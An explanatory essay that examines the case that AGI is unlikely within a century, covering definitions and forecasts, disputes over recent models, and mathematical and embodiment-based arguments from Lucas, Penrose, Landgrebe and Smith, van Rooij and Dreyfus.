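# The case that artificial general intelligence is unlikely within a century, and the capabilities skeptics say AI lacks

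## What the skeptics claim, and what counts as artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Several AI companies say they aim to build one. Many researchers and philosophers doubt that the companies will succeed, at least on their stated schedules. Journalists tend to call all these doubters skeptics, but the label covers four claims of very different strength.

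The impossibility claim is that no computer will ever have general intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defend it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that nobody can write a mathematical model of the human mind good enough for a computer to run.

The century claim is that AGI is possible but unlikely within the next hundred years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes this view. When Martin Ford asked him, for the interview book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), by what year AGI had an even chance of existing, Brooks chose 2200. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written against the skeptics, lists as a frequent argument the looser claim that superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years away. But superintelligence means ability well beyond the human level, so even a sound argument that it is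 that distant would not settle when AGI might arrive.

The route claim is that today's techniques, above all larger language models, will not lead to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, and that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed.

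The last, near-term claim is that AGI will not arrive within about a decade. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued in a 2023 essay that the chance of "transformative" AGI by 2043 was below 1%. Their estimate extends beyond the coming decade but does not address whether AGI will arrive by 2080.

If computers can never have general intelligence, then no method will produce it in ten years or in a hundred. But a long delay would not show that it is impossible. AGI in 2060 would prove right those who said "not within a decade" and count heavily against Brooks. The claim that language models are the wrong route to AGI does not include a date. If somebody built AGI in 2031 by a method nobody has yet tried, Marcus would be right about language models and the near-term skeptics would be wrong. It is also possible that larger language models will produce AGI, but not until 2070. Someone certain that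 language models will fail therefore still needs a separate argument about how long the replacement will take, and that argument is often missing.

### Language models and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that developers train to predict text. The training program feeds the network a stretch of writing, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

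The resulting model continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its output and, increasingly, on mathematics and programming problems where software can check the solutions. When people then use the model, its weights normally stay fixed. It produces one token at a time, adding each to the running text before producing the next. Any information carried from one step of a task to the next is stored in that text or in files that the surrounding software keeps. This software can also pass the model's output to a web browser or a code interpreter and feed back the results. A model working in such a loop is usually called an agent.

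The route claim starts with the question of whether next-word prediction can yield anything general. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, though their promoters present them as fit to do science and repair social services. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes the opposite view in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He says that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Both sides describe the training correctly but disagree about what a network has to acquire to do well at it, and that can't be settled from the description of the training alone.

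Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. Questions or answers may have leaked into the training data (contamination), and the score also depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during the test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems reach the top of the scale. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the human researchers say they checked every citation.) A high score is direct evidence of how well a system does on tasks like those in the benchmark, but how much it shows about other tasks is debatable.

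### What a date means

People usually quote a timeline, a forecast of when AGI will arrive, as a single year. In most cases that year is the forecaster's median, the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The other 50% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Two forecasters can share a median of 2047 and still differ greatly about 2100, with one giving AGI a 95% chance by then and the other 60%. The near-term claim and the century claim are both about how likely AGI is by a certain date, so a median alone may not show whether someone holds either claim.

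"This century" and "within a century" also set different deadlines. Counting from 2026, the first is 74 years away and the second is 100. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, about 0.8%, then the chance that it arrives is 45% by the end of 2100 and 55% by 2126. Someone who accepts those numbers can truthfully say both that AGI will probably not come this century and that it will probably come within a hundred years.

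### How the definition moves the date

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in current use. Most of the disagreement about dates comes out of three broad types.

OpenAI's charter has the best-known economic definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into breadth, across many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning that nobody has to direct each action. The charter does not say which work counts or how to count it, so "most" can be read in many ways. Hanna and Bender note that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed, in a leaked document, on a test that is far easier to check, which is whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That test is precise, but a system could pass it without being general.

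A stricter type of definition excludes physical tasks but sets a higher standard for cognitive ones. One version, which forecasters call top-human-expert-dominating AI, covers systems that equal or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and that could therefore automate nearly all remote work. A system might do most paid work tolerably and still fall well short of this standard.

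Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worked with the most demanding type of definition, under which AI can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They read this as including physical labor, so AGI by their definition can't arrive until there are cheap, capable robots and enough chips and electricity to run them, even if the software is ready decades earlier.

Forecasts can vary widely with the definition used, as a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Someone who accepts the 2116 date can say that full automation will probably not come this century but will probably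 come within a hundred years. The 2047 date for HLMI falls within both periods. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the need to deploy full automation in the economy, but the survey only asks whether such machines *could* exist. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be close to beating them at every occupation. A good part of the 69-year gap probably reflects how the question's wording affected respondents.

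Definitions of AGI also change over time. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* recounts that the early idea of AGI included physical jobs such as making a cup of coffee or fixing a car, and that most of the field moved to narrower definitions when robotics lagged behind computing. Narrowing the definition brings AGI closer even if no machine has improved. Skeptics can also push AGI further away by making the definition more demanding.

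### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level idea, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as writing more cautiously.

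Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips trained the model, was blunter. He announced on September 6 that AGI had arrived, and Marcus asked whether Huang didn't have a financial incentive to say so, Fortune (2026) reported. Huang had made the same claim in March about an earlier generation of systems, according to Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). Neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold. To fill that gap, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the years, and found that none is generally accepted.

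ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on its newest test, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a step change but adds that the organization is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the test consists of small closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, while life outside them is open-ended. This caution is especially credible because a benchmark's makers have good reason to play up a record score.

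Marcus objected that declaring victory without a definition causes confusion. As a definition, he offered ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up earlier, with success at eight or more counting as strong evidence of generality. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reported that Astra manages one or two by Marcus's count. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, complained that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some force, since the list includes Nobel-caliber discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Marcus also co-wrote a much less demanding standard, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains and weights each at 10%. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%.

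None of this shows that Astra is AGI on OpenAI's own terms. The company reports that Astra scored 41.4% on a benchmark of multi-step business workflows and 59.3% on one of realistic office tasks. These scores do not measure the share of "economically valuable work" Astra can do, but they do not look like the scores of a system that outperforms people at most of it. Huxiu goes further and treats the disagreement itself as proof that AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end the dispute. This does not follow, since people with incompatible definitions would keep disagreeing about any system.

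The argument has since moved to newer models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. His standard was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. The gaps he describes are no longer simple errors. The model chose a research question, found the data and wrote a paper that he rated above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He also had the model plan a business, but he stopped the trial before he could learn whether it could run one.

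On November 22 Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, had arrived. Two days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, that he had made with Claude, and two organizations that reviewed the code were confident that it was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. The result is spectacular, but it is evidence of a system's level of ability more than of its generality. Musser illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

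### The shape of the capability arguments

El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reported a reply to Musk from Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. LeCun said that there was apparently superintelligence but still no car that drives itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His reply contains most of an argument that recurs throughout the skeptical literature, applied to different abilities. The full argument is that present systems cannot do X, that general intelligence needs X, and that X will not come soon.

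LeCun stated the first step and implied the second. That was enough to answer Musk, whose claim was about the present. Any claim about the future also needs the third step, which people often leave unstated.

The steps fail in different ways. "Present systems cannot do X" is an observation that can go out of date within months. "General intelligence needs X" depends on the definition of general intelligence. Driving, for example, counts if AGI includes physical work but may not if AGI is limited to what people do at a computer. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet and should learn better than people do from far less reading. Someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter can reply that the amount a system has read does not matter if it does the work.

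The middle and last steps must also both be true, and doubts about them add up. AGI can arrive by a given date only if X arrives by then or AGI turns out not to need X, so the chance of AGI by that date can be as high as the sum of those two chances. A skeptic who gives X a 10% chance of arriving by 2126, and allows a 30% chance that AGI doesn't need it, has shown only that AGI by 2126 is at most 40% likely.

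The evidence needed to show that X, a capability skeptics say AI lacks, "will not come soon" depends on the claim it supports. For the near-term claim, "soon" means within about ten years, and the state of current research is decent evidence over that span. The route claim doesn't need a date, but it does need a reason why more training of the present kind will not produce X. The century claim needs much more support because it has to cover every method anyone will try before 2126, including those nobody has thought of yet.

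## Arguments from mathematics that no computer could match human intelligence

A mathematical proof could rule out every method of building AGI, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Faster computers have not made this problem, called the halting problem, any more solvable. If AGI were impossible in the same sense, there would be no arrival date to forecast.

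The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose looked to logic for a proof that no computer could match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith argue from the behavior of complex systems. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue from computational complexity, the study of how fast the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Their conclusion is weaker, since they accept that AGI is possible in principle and deny only that anyone could get it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

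### Gödel's theorem and what a person can see

A formal system is a list of axioms plus rules for deriving theorems from them, precise enough for a computer to check any proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in it.

Gödel showed how to build, for any F, a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, a computer could check the proof by calculation. F is strong enough to reproduce that calculation, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. This is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, so G is true.

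*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) traces the argument against machine minds to Lucas in 1961 and to Penrose's books of 1989 and 1994. The argument supposes that a computer matches some person's mathematical ability. The statements the computer would ever put forward as proved are the theorems of a formal system F, which has a Gödel sentence G that the computer cannot prove. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so the computer does not match the person after all. A programmer could add G to the axioms, but the enlarged system would have a new Gödel sentence, which the person could also see is true.

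The standard reply is that the person has not established G. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent, and nothing in the argument provides that knowledge. This is easy to miss because the textbook examples of F are simple systems that mathematicians have trusted for a century. Lucas needs an F that captures everything a particular person could ever prove. Written out as a program, it might be enormous, and there is no reason to think that the person could inspect it and see that it will never produce a contradiction. Experts have been wrong even about short systems. Gottlob Frege built his logic on a handful of axioms and believed them consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction.

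The argument supports a more modest conclusion, which Paul Benacerraf drew in 1967. People might be machines, but if a person's mathematical ability is equivalent to some program, that person cannot both know which program it is and prove the program sound.

In his 1994 book, Penrose tried to close the gap by arguing that mathematicians know their own methods are sound, so if they learned that those methods amounted to F, they would know that F was sound too. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines.

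Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, but mathematicians and language models sometimes do. Both make claims, find errors and take some of the claims back. A program that makes mistakes can still print G and be right. Turing had already pointed out in a 1947 lecture that theorems like Gödel's do not limit the intelligence of a machine that does not claim to be infallible.

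C. H. Whiteley made fun of the argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, though everybody else can assert it without trouble. We don't usually take this as a sign that other people are more intelligent than Lucas. Even if a computer couldn't assert its own Gödel sentence, this would matter little for AGI, because almost no intellectual task consists of doing so.

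### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith conclude in their book, without using Gödel, that AGI is impossible. They say that computers can only run mathematical models, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that no mathematical model can predict the behavior of a complex system well enough to emulate it.

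Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense and contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as clockwork, whose behavior can be captured in explicit equations. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features they ascribe to complex systems. The parts change over time, different parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. An energy supply keeps the system away from equilibrium, its boundary keeps moving, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. The seventh feature is non-ergodicity, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026) build the formal version of their case on it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

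A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives an average near 3.5, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once. Formally, an ergodic system cannot be split into regions, each with positive probability, that a run never leaves. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the two averages agree for any such system.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a game, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win plus one loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

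Four players who between them get every possible pair of results will hold $225, $90, $90 and $36 after two rounds. Their average is $110.25, yet three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150 because of a few enormous winners, while the typical player has about 52 cents. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what was going to happen to any one player.

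In machine learning theory, a low average error on the training examples guarantees low error later only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so that new situations always fall partly outside the distribution the training data came from. They conclude that no amount of data would be an adequate sample of human intelligence.

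Machine learning systems often do worse when their inputs change, and engineers spend a lot of effort on the problem. But the inference is still weak. The gamble described above is non-ergodic, yet its rules never change, so anybody who watches a few hundred rounds can estimate the odds and the two multipliers, and then work out what happens to both the crowd and the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith need a world whose rules change in ways that can't be predicted from the past, which is a different property from non-ergodicity. They grant that the example does not generalize to real complex systems, but they offer no other example in which non-ergodicity alone prevents learning.

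The lack of a guarantee does not mean that a computer will fail. People also learn from the past in a changing world, with no guarantee of how they will perform in the future. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But they also describe themselves as strict materialists, so on their own view the brain does this by physical means, which past evolution and experience shaped. If the past can equip a brain for new situations, we need a reason why it could not do the same for a computer.

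### Could a computer simulate the brain?

Some defenders of neural networks reply with the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this settles little, because the theorems apply only to a fixed function and show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

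A better reply comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't meet Deutsch's strict standard for quantum systems, so the computer has to be a quantum computer. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate a brain, and the simulation would respond as the brain does. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) cites the principle as one reason to regard the question as open.

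One of Landgrebe and Smith's three answers is that the principle is a conjecture, which they think modern physics does not support. This is fair, since a conjecture cannot refute their claim, but the reply does not help them prove that claim.

They also point out that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, that means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody knows how to measure this. This is their best answer, but it changes their claim. They now argue that nobody could obtain the model, rather than that a computer could not run it. Measurement problems can last for centuries, but they are not impossible to solve in the way that the halting problem is, and AGI does not obviously need a particle-by-particle copy of a brain.

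Their remaining answer is that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a person also follows only one trajectory. If a simulated brain received the same inputs as a particular woman and responded as she would, it would be as intelligent as she is, whether or not it could forecast anything.

### Known methods and possible methods

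William Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he points out that the book's "cannot" could mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. The book asserts the second and gives the halting problem as its example of mathematical impossibility. But Turing proved the halting problem unsolvable by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, and the book contains no such derivation. Its evidence is that "existing" mathematics and "any known type" of model have failed.

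According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith hold that the mathematics needed would require future discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that leaders in the field, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. Physicists before Newton could have said the same about the mathematics of motion. Rapaport also notes that a textbook on complex systems cited in their book contradicts them, describing such systems as algorithmic.

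The book likens AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of engineering can produce because it would violate well-tested physical laws. But nobody has named a law that AGI would break.

### Does AGI need a model of the brain?

Even with a proof that nobody can model the brain, Landgrebe and Smith would still need their premise that emulating the brain is the only way to get human-level intelligence. This premise is the least secure part of their argument. Chess programs beat every human player without modeling a player's brain. Rapaport makes a similar point with steam engines, which count as complex systems by their book's definition, but which engineers built without a complete mathematical account of what happens inside.

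Rapaport quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard human drivers don't meet. A car with an imperfect model would still be a success if it had fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some of its accidents were of new kinds. Rapaport thinks incomplete models may even be necessary, because a mind that tried to take everything into account would never act.

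Simon turns this into a dilemma about "coping", the book's word for how people get along in a complex world. If people cope with hurricanes at all, they do it with rough and often faulty predictions, the best of which come from computer models. If rough models are enough for coping, computers can have them too. If they are not enough, people don't cope with hurricanes either, and AGI does not need to.

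He also distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a given storm will reach land, but they can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, if a person's brain can't be copied exactly, that would be a problem for anyone hoping to upload themselves to a computer, but it would not prevent someone from building a different system with human-level intelligence.

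Landgrebe and Smith could argue instead that a machine doesn't have to copy any particular brain but does have to be complex in the same technical sense. Simon considers this argument and replies that computers can already run systems with the features on the list. One of his examples is neural network training, during which the weights keep changing, small differences can send the process down different paths, and a run can get stuck in one region and never explore the rest. He does not claim that this makes networks intelligent, but it does mean that a further argument is needed to show that complexity separates brains from computers.

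### The 2019 claim about dialogue

One part of the theory, its claim about dialogue, has since been tested. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI requires the ability to emulate human behavior in dialogue, and that no program can do this because the behavior cannot be modeled mathematically. They named three hurdles they considered insurmountable: dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, it varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough training data, and much of what speakers mean is implicit, so a machine cannot recover it from the words. At the time, they could say that no program, from ELIZA in the 1960s to Siri and Alexa, had come close.

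They also wrote that a machine whose work is communication should be able to talk about an open-ended variety of subjects without people having to make a special effort because it is a machine. In ordinary use, current chatbots do much of this. People ask them follow-up questions, change the subject, leave things unsaid and make jokes, and usually get a relevant answer. The book had said that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed for a machine to give responses appropriate to a conversation as a whole. In 2023, Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, though he added that it did not understand what it was saying.

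No revolution in mathematics came in between. The transformer, the network design that Bui credits with fueling the AI boom, dates from 2017, two years before the paper. Developers made it larger and trained it on far more text. That text still covered only a tiny fraction of all possible conversations, but it was enough for the models to handle conversations they had never seen.

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that fluent conversation is not mastery of dialogue "in its full generality", the phrase they used in 2019. In 2026 they describe language models as partial models that mostly get syntax right. That is a low estimate of systems that can follow an argument over many turns, though these systems still misread people, and nobody has shown that they match humans in every kind of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith have a strong reason to deny that chatbots have mastered language. According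 to Rapaport, their book treats such mastery as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so admitting that a chatbot had it would mean admitting that AGI had arrived.

They now expect language models to fail tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material, because the models will be unable to deal with sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction has already proved false, since almost any long conversation with a model contains such sequences. They could fairly object that acting well in open-ended human affairs is harder than handling new sentences. But that claim needs evidence from those affairs, because the mathematics of ergodicity does not show how hard it is to act well in them.

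### Learning human behavior from examples

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a theorem about an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real company has. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, and can draw error-free examples of human behavior, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The researchers also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and ask whether Dr. Ingenia can find it.

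In the formal version, each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits (zeros and ones). *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B(s)* is the part of it that would be human-like in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia has a memory limit *K* and must find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that meets this condition for situations drawn at random:

Probability that *A(s)* is in *B(s)* ≥ |*B(s)*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

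The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If two out of ten possible behaviors are human-like, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and a program that reached 21% would pass. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with a probability that meets the same lenient standard. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

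To show that it is intractable, they connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of examples, each consisting of *n* bits and a yes/no label, and knows that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than a tiny margin, 1/2^(n^c) for a constant *c* between 0 and 1. The task is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve such problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

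The proof then supposes that a fast method M for AI-by-Learning exists. M receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and returns a program. That program is tested on fresh examples, and the whole process is repeated many times to find the best program. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because no program could do so otherwise. If it does not, no perfect program exists, because M would have found a program that beats chance. M would therefore give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

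Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude from it that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity such as language. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say that rigorous tests will expose them.

### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the informal argument takes its examples from human behavior, while the proof requires the learning method M to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some source, but not that they all fail on human behavior.

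A small example shows how large the difference is. A function that gives a yes or no answer for every string of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the answers are arbitrary, a learner has to see every one. After a trillion examples it would have seen fewer than one in a billion billion, and could only guess the rest. If instead the learner knows that the answer copies one of the 100 bits, but not which one, each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate is left is about 1 in 10,000.

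The theorem itself deals with a subtler difficulty, because in Perfect-vs-Chance a short program may exist and still be impractical to find. For example, a cipher with a secret 100-bit key follows a short rule, but if there is no shortcut, testing every key at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. The learner therefore also needs a practical way to find the rule, and that depends on whether the patterns in the data suit its method.

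Guerzhoy argues that human behavior has a lot of structure that learning methods can use. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and natural images are built up from smaller patterns in regular ways. Learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some kinds of patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit images, and researchers trained them in 2012 to classify the photographs in a large collection called ImageNet. The van Rooij proof would work the same way if we replaced "human behavior" with "ImageNet labels". It would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet networks learned to do it. The same reasoning would even imply that learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium gray is intractable.

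Van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty, because they think real engineers have messier data than Dr. Ingenia and so face a harder task. Guerzhoy answers that their version of the problem is easier in some respects but harder in another, since real engineers only need a method that works on human data.

Guerzhoy considers one way to repair the proof but finds it unpromising. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, including encryption, so some human behavior may be as hard to learn as a cipher. But learning may become easy if the training data contain the intermediate steps or computer code for the algorithm. If the data leave out a secret key, the learner will fail, but so would a human without the key. A successful repair would have to identify human behavior that is both unlearnable and important for general intelligence.

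Language models offer a partial check on the theorem's conclusions. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would incur an average penalty of about 11.5 per token in training. Trained models do far better on text they have not seen, so on written language they far exceed the theorem's very low bar. Van Rooij and colleagues would say that this success cannot extend to situations as complex as those humans face. But the theorem describes how the required resources grow with *n* in the worst case. It does not give a value of *n* at which learning should start to fail on human data, so we can't use it to predict whether progress will stall with the next generation of models.

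Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has no proof that machines can learn the whole range of human behavior, and he agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. The theorem does not settle whether machines can match human intelligence, which still depends on how much structure human behavior has and whether engineers can find learning methods that exploit it.

### What the arguments would mean for dates

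If Lucas and Penrose were right, no computer could ever have all of human mathematical insight. That would rule out AGI only if AGI needs all of that insight. Penrose also suspects that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, and his argument would not apply to a device built to use the same processes.

Landgrebe and Smith also mean to show that the probability of AGI is zero at every date. If they have shown only what Rapaport thinks they have, AGI has to wait for new mathematics, and their argument does not establish how long that will take. One could try to support the century claim using the age of calculus, which is about 350 years. If advances on that scale arrive at random, once every 350 years on average, the chance of another within the next hundred years is about 25%. That would be an argument for a late date, but only if AGI needs such an advance, which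 the progress of chatbots since 2019 has made harder to believe.

Van Rooij and colleagues write about the next few decades, but their theorem doesn't specify a period. If human behavior were as hard to learn as their worst case, learning it would take more computing power than any foreseeable growth could provide, even over a century. The theorem would then support the century claim for every method that learns from samples of behavior. It would not cover a method that uses other information, such as a detailed brain scan.

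A reader who finds all three arguments unconvincing may still want to allow for some chance that one of them, or an improved version, is sound. For example, someone who would otherwise put the probability of AGI by 2126 at 60%, but sees a 5% chance that AGI is impossible, should lower the estimate to 57%.

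## Arguments from the body and the physical world

Other skeptics think intelligence depends on having a body, whereas the mathematical arguments would apply equally to a mind without one. They argue that people become intelligent by growing up in a physical and social world, where they handle objects, have needs and deal with other people, and that a computer does none of this.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

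The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave this view its classic form. The RAND Corporation, then an important center of AI research, hired him as a consultant in 1964. According to Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), the leaders of RAND's AI project called his report nonsense and opposed publishing it, but it later became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and reissued it in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a long new introduction.

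The programs Hubert Dreyfus attacked followed rules that people had written out. He objected that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot state it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and for a given tilt, the curvature of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it would not help them ride. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart found the same problem in programs meant to reproduce expert judgment, such as medical diagnosis. Experts asked to explain what they do usually give the kind of rules that less skilled people follow, so a program built from their explanations performs worse than the experts themselves.

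Dreyfus also argued that a program cannot determine from rules alone which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse race can write down rules about the horse's record and the jockey's. But on a particular day the deciding fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A programmer can add rules for both, but there will always be another such fact, and the program also needs rules for when each rule applies. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out as important before they start reasoning.

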